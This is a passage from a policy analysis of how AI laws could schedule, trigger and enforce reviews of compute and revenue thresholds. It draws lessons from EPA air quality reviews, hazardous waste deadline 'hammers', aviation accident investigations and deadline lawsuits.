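Finally, EPA has mostly had to decide whether to tighten a standard, while a compute threshold may need to fall as training gets more efficient and rise as ordinary models grow. The rate of efficiency gains is also uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. EPA can decide whether to change a standard by asking what protects public health. An AI law needs a similar test, or the reviewer won't know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

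### What one late year costs

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Several other estimates from 2026 are close to four months. At four months per doubling, task length grows 8-fold in a year (three doublings) and about 33,000-fold in five years (15 doublings).

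| Time since the last review | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (yearly review on time) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years (yearly review one year late) | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 years | 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

A one-year delay lengthens a five-year review cycle by a fifth but doubles a yearly one. On the yearly cycle, the delay leaves a threshold out of date by two 8-fold steps instead of one, or a factor of 64 instead of 8.

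These figures measure task length, not danger. A model that can work eight times as long on software is not eight times as likely to help someone make a weapon. The trend may not last either. Anthropic gives examples of tasks lasting four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that, so growth slowed from about 22-fold in the first year to 8-fold in the second. Five more years at the four-month pace would produce models that could do about 190 years of full-time human work in a single task, which is not a sound basis for a law. Even the slower trend makes a five-year interval look too long for AI, and it suggests that a yearly review has to be small enough to finish in a year.

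### A fixed date or a triggering event

The air quality cases support setting a fixed date for reviewing AI thresholds. The 1985 sulfur dioxide suit relied on EPA's own evidence and failed to force a revision, while the 2022 suit relied on a missed deadline and won a binding schedule. The EU has a duty to change its compute threshold "when necessary", so anyone who sued to enforce that duty would be in much the same position as the 1985 plaintiffs.

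However, fixed review dates can't be timed to sudden changes. In aviation safety, accidents trigger reviews instead. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and its findings can lead the Federal Aviation Administration to change its requirements. McCray and colleagues count this as planned adaptation because the government pays for the investigators before it knows what they will find.

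*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a measurable event for AI. The measure is the gain in capability between two successive frontier models from the same company, divided by the time between them. The company crosses the threshold if that rate is at least five times a baseline rate and the models are at least three months apart. For example, if a company's baseline was 2 points a month on some capability scale, a gain of 40 points in four months would cross the threshold. A company that released a model every two months could never meet the three-month condition, so a second version compares the newest model with one at least three months older. The proposal concerns AI speeding up a company's own progress, but a law could use a similar formula to start a review.

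The weakness is that regulators and companies could argue for months over whether the event had happened, because the company holds the scores and dates and the answer depends on which test it uses. Simpler events, such as a doubling in the number of models above the threshold or a developer reporting a serious incident to the state, would leave less room for argument. Either kind of event works best when added to a fixed review date, so that it can bring a review forward but never postpone one.

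### Quick updates and full reviews

Several researchers want regulators to be able to change the threshold quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the EU's delegated acts as an example to follow and suggests recalibrating the threshold by testing models against known capability benchmarks. That recalibration could take much less work than EPA's one early revision of an air standard, the 2024 fine particle limit, which still took 32 months.

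But much of the criticism of compute thresholds is not about the number. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the main thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that has already been trained
- reusing parts of existing models
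- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation at inference

It also describes a detailed framework for updating the EU's threshold, which covers training only and leaves inference as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

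Moving the 10^26 threshold up or down would not solve any of these problems, so regulators would need a fuller review of whether to measure something else. EPA changed what it measured twice through its particulate matter reviews, moving from all airborne particles to PM10 and then to PM2.5. McCray and colleagues question whether EPA would have made those changes as readily without a required series of reviews. This is the best argument for keeping a full review of AI thresholds alongside the quick update.

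A quick update could replace the full review, as EPA's reconsiderations seem to have done after 2020. An AI law could state that a quick update does not move the date of the next full review. The Clean Air Act didn't say so, and the D.C. Circuit had to decide the question in 2026.

Another approach is a definition that moves as AI improves, so it needs no updating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. But a company can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify, and, as with California's definitions, a model can stop qualifying just because others overtake it. The definition also leaves out narrow systems, such as a model built only for biology, though the paper suggests that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover some of them.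 The paper acknowledges that regulators more often use computation, revenue or spending.

### What happens when the date passes

None of the current AI laws imposes an automatic consequence if a regulator misses a review. Congress included one, which lawyers call a "hammer," in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. If EPA had not set a treatment standard for a waste in time, the law barred companies from disposing of that waste on land.

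Congress attached different consequences to different deadlines, so the law is a rough experiment. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) sets out the schedule.

| Wastes | EPA's deadline | If EPA missed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-thirds of the wastes on EPA's 1984 list | August 1988 and June 1989 | Landfills had to meet stricter requirements, and companies had to certify that they had looked for treatment | EPA missed the dates for some wastes |
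| All wastes on the 1984 list | May 1990 | Total ban on land disposal | EPA says it met the date |
| Wastes listed later | Six months after listing | Nothing automatic | EPA missed the dates and was still writing rules in the 1990s |

EPA claimed in its *Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes and Hazardous Debris* (1992) that it had met its deadlines for the wastes facing the total ban. These included the wastes it had left under the weaker restriction, for which it set standards in its last big rule, EPA (1990). For the newly listed wastes, EPA agreed to a schedule in a consent decree only after the Environmental Defense Fund sued. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, that decree and a separate court ruling led to four rounds of rules between 1991 and 1998.

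The same agency therefore met the deadline backed by a total ban and missed the deadlines that had no ban. The comparison is imperfect because six months is very little time to write a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* puts the average at one to two years. EPA was also working toward the 1990 deadline when rules for some of the later wastes came due, so the ban may have sped up one group of rules by slowing down another.

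The threat of a ban was credible partly because EPA could postpone it for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste. In 1990, EPA gave some oil refinery wastes six more months.

A consequence for missing a deadline is much weaker if the agency that missed it can postpone the consequence for its own convenience. The Clean Air Act had such a consequence, known as a "hammer," for toxic air pollutants. Friedland (2002), in *EPA Revises the Requirements of the MACT Hammer*, explains that EPA missed its November 2000 deadline to set standards for more than 25 types of industrial source. The Act then required the affected plants to start applying for individual state permits in May 2002. According to the law firm Honigman, EPA changed its rules forty days before that date so that the plants could file a short registration form, with detailed applications due only if EPA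 had not finished its standards by May 2004. The Sierra Club sued, and the two sides settled on a new schedule. EPA had a reason to wait, because individual permits would have meant a lot of work for states and companies that its own standards might soon make pointless, but it had created that problem by missing its deadline.

Hammers can also produce bad rules. The Congressional Research Service describes a case study in which the agency met its deadlines but neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Sylvester adds that a hammer may lock in a poor default written by legislators who lack expertise. Congress may also never agree on a default, because it has to be unpleasant enough to make the agency act but acceptable enough for legislators to vote for it. Sylvester would rather have courts enforce deadlines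 strictly.

Lipton (2026) thinks in *Statutory Hammers* that the benefits of automatic defaults have grown because companies now challenge so many rules in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote strict mortgage standards that would take effect automatically if a new consumer agency did not issue its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied data, won some changes and did not sue. For debit card fees, Congress set no default and told the Federal Reserve to write a limit, which has been in court on and off since 2011. The debit card case only partly supports Lipton's view, because the merchants who sued wanted a lower limit, and a default would not necessarily have satisfied them. Lipton names artificial intelligence among the subjects where Congress will be tempted to leave the hard decisions to agencies.

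Choosing a default is harder for AI than for hazardous waste. If a law lowered the compute threshold tenfold whenever a review was late, the largest developers would have little reason to push for the review, because they already exceed the threshold. The change would mostly affect companies with smaller models, and it would be a mistake if the threshold ought to rise. The 1984 ban worked because almost every company that produced the waste wanted EPA to finish. A better default for AI would burden the largest developers without changing the threshold, for example by requiring an outside audit until the review is done. California has already dropped one audit requirement, so such a default would be hard to pass there.

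### Advice due before the decision

CASAC's advice was most useful when the Administrator ignored it, as the 2009 ruling on fine particles showed. In the Missouri lead case, the judge set a separate deadline for the staff paper. An AI law could likewise require advisers to publish their findings on a fixed date, even if the decision is late.

All five programs that McCray and colleagues studied separated the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rules. Congress strengthened this separation in aviation in 1975 by making the safety board independent of the Department of Transportation, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics said that officials had resisted the board's advice. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations for all kinds of transportation, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them.

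The same survey found that the highway safety agency had evaluated many of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the results to adjust a rule. California's yearly recommendations could also go unused, since the Legislature doesn't have to respond to them. Requiring a vote or a written answer within a few months would help, though legislators could still answer that they saw no need for a change.

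One objection to relying on advisers is that they are easy to remove, as the dismissal of CASAC in 2025 showed. Another problem for AI is that many of the best-informed people work for the developers, so a panel that excludes them to protect its independence may lack information. Giving an independent panel the legal right to see developers' test results would partly solve this.

Research funding matters as much as the panel. Congress gave EPA considerably more than it had requested to study particulate matter, and the National Academy of Sciences helped focus a ten-year research program on the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that scheduling a review itself encourages research, because there is little reason to fund research on a decision that looks permanent.

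### Who may sue

Lawsuits over missed deadlines restarted air quality reviews that had stalled for years, but a lawsuit is too slow to enforce a yearly cycle. If a suit over a missed AI review took as long as the suits against EPA typically did, about three and a half years, three more reviews would come due before it produced a decision. For short cycles, an automatic consequence for missing a deadline would matter more than the right to sue.

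If lawmakers do allow suits, they should say what a judge must do when an agency misses a deadline. Sylvester explains that federal courts disagree on this. The Tenth Circuit has held that a judge must order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory deadline. The D.C. Circuit weighs the delay against the agency's other priorities, and it once declined to enforce a deadline for generic drug applications even though it recognized that Congress wanted faster decisions. The D.C. Circuit's approach lets an overworked agency do its most important work first, but it makes a yearly deadline nearly optional.

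Safety groups and AI developers could both have reasons to want a review, because the threshold might move either way. But the air quality record suggests that neither side will sue over a missed deadline if it expects to dislike the result. Deadline suits that anyone can bring are usually criticized for letting whoever sues set the agenda, but there is also a risk that no one will sue. A law could give the job of enforcing the deadline to an official with no stake in the outcome, such as a state auditor, who could sue or publish a notice of default as soon as the date passed.

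### An agency or the legislature

EPA's revised standards become binding without a vote in Congress, so a suit over a missed deadline can lead to a stricter limit. A similar suit in California could lead only to a report.

Leaving the decision to an agency has its own drawbacks. The White House stopped one ozone revision in 2011, and EPA's judgment of the fine particle limit went from "adequate" to "too weak" when the Administrator changed. A legislature is more accountable and can write detailed rules. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* observes that much of the hazardous waste law read more like agency regulations than like legislation. A legislature can also restore a policy that a court has rejected, as Congress did in 1996 for EPA's approach to certain wastewaters (Federal Register, 1996). But Congress rarely acts on such subjects, and a threshold that is 8-fold out of date after a year needs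 more frequent updates.

In a mixed design, the legislature could set the threshold's purpose and its upper and lower bounds, and let an agency choose the number between them. Or the agency's proposal could take effect unless legislators rejected it in time, which is roughly how the EU's delegated acts work. A 1990 American law on food labels used a related device, making the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules final if it did not issue final rules within 24 months. In an American state, opponents might challenge a mixed design in court as giving too much lawmaking power to an agency.

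### The case for stable rules

Frequent revision can cause problems even when agencies meet their deadlines. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make a company comply with a rule that the agency may soon soften or drop. Officials told them that reopening old rules uses up a small budget for writing new ones, and that an agency that keeps changing its mind may look weak or easily swayed. McCray and colleagues also suggest that companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. AI developers plan large training runs well in advance, so changing a threshold during a run could be costly.

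*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that a rule has to be specific to mean anything, but that a very specific rule leaves lawmakers with an outdated standard when the technology changes. Lawmakers can keep a threshold adjustable and still make changes less disruptive, for example by applying a new threshold only to models whose training starts several months after its announcement.

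They could also publish a formula in advance. Federal rules let credit card companies charge late fees up to a set amount without justifying them, and that amount rises with inflation. Lipton reports that the amount for a first late payment rose from $25 in 2010 to $30 by 2024. A similar formula would work for the $500 million revenue threshold, at least for adjusting to inflation, but it would work poorly for a compute threshold because nobody knows the right rate. If the computation needed for a given ability falls 3-fold in a year, the matching threshold drops from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^25 operations, but if it falls 60-fold, the threshold drops to less than 2 × 10^24. Reviewers would have to choose a rate, and the experts they consulted would probably disagree.

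*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that even a threshold that adjusts itself has the wrong target, and it proposes regulating companies instead of models. Developers now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins. Lawmakers would have to revise a test based on company size much less often than one based on training computation. However, a small company could train a dangerous model, and the law wouldn't cover the company until it grew.
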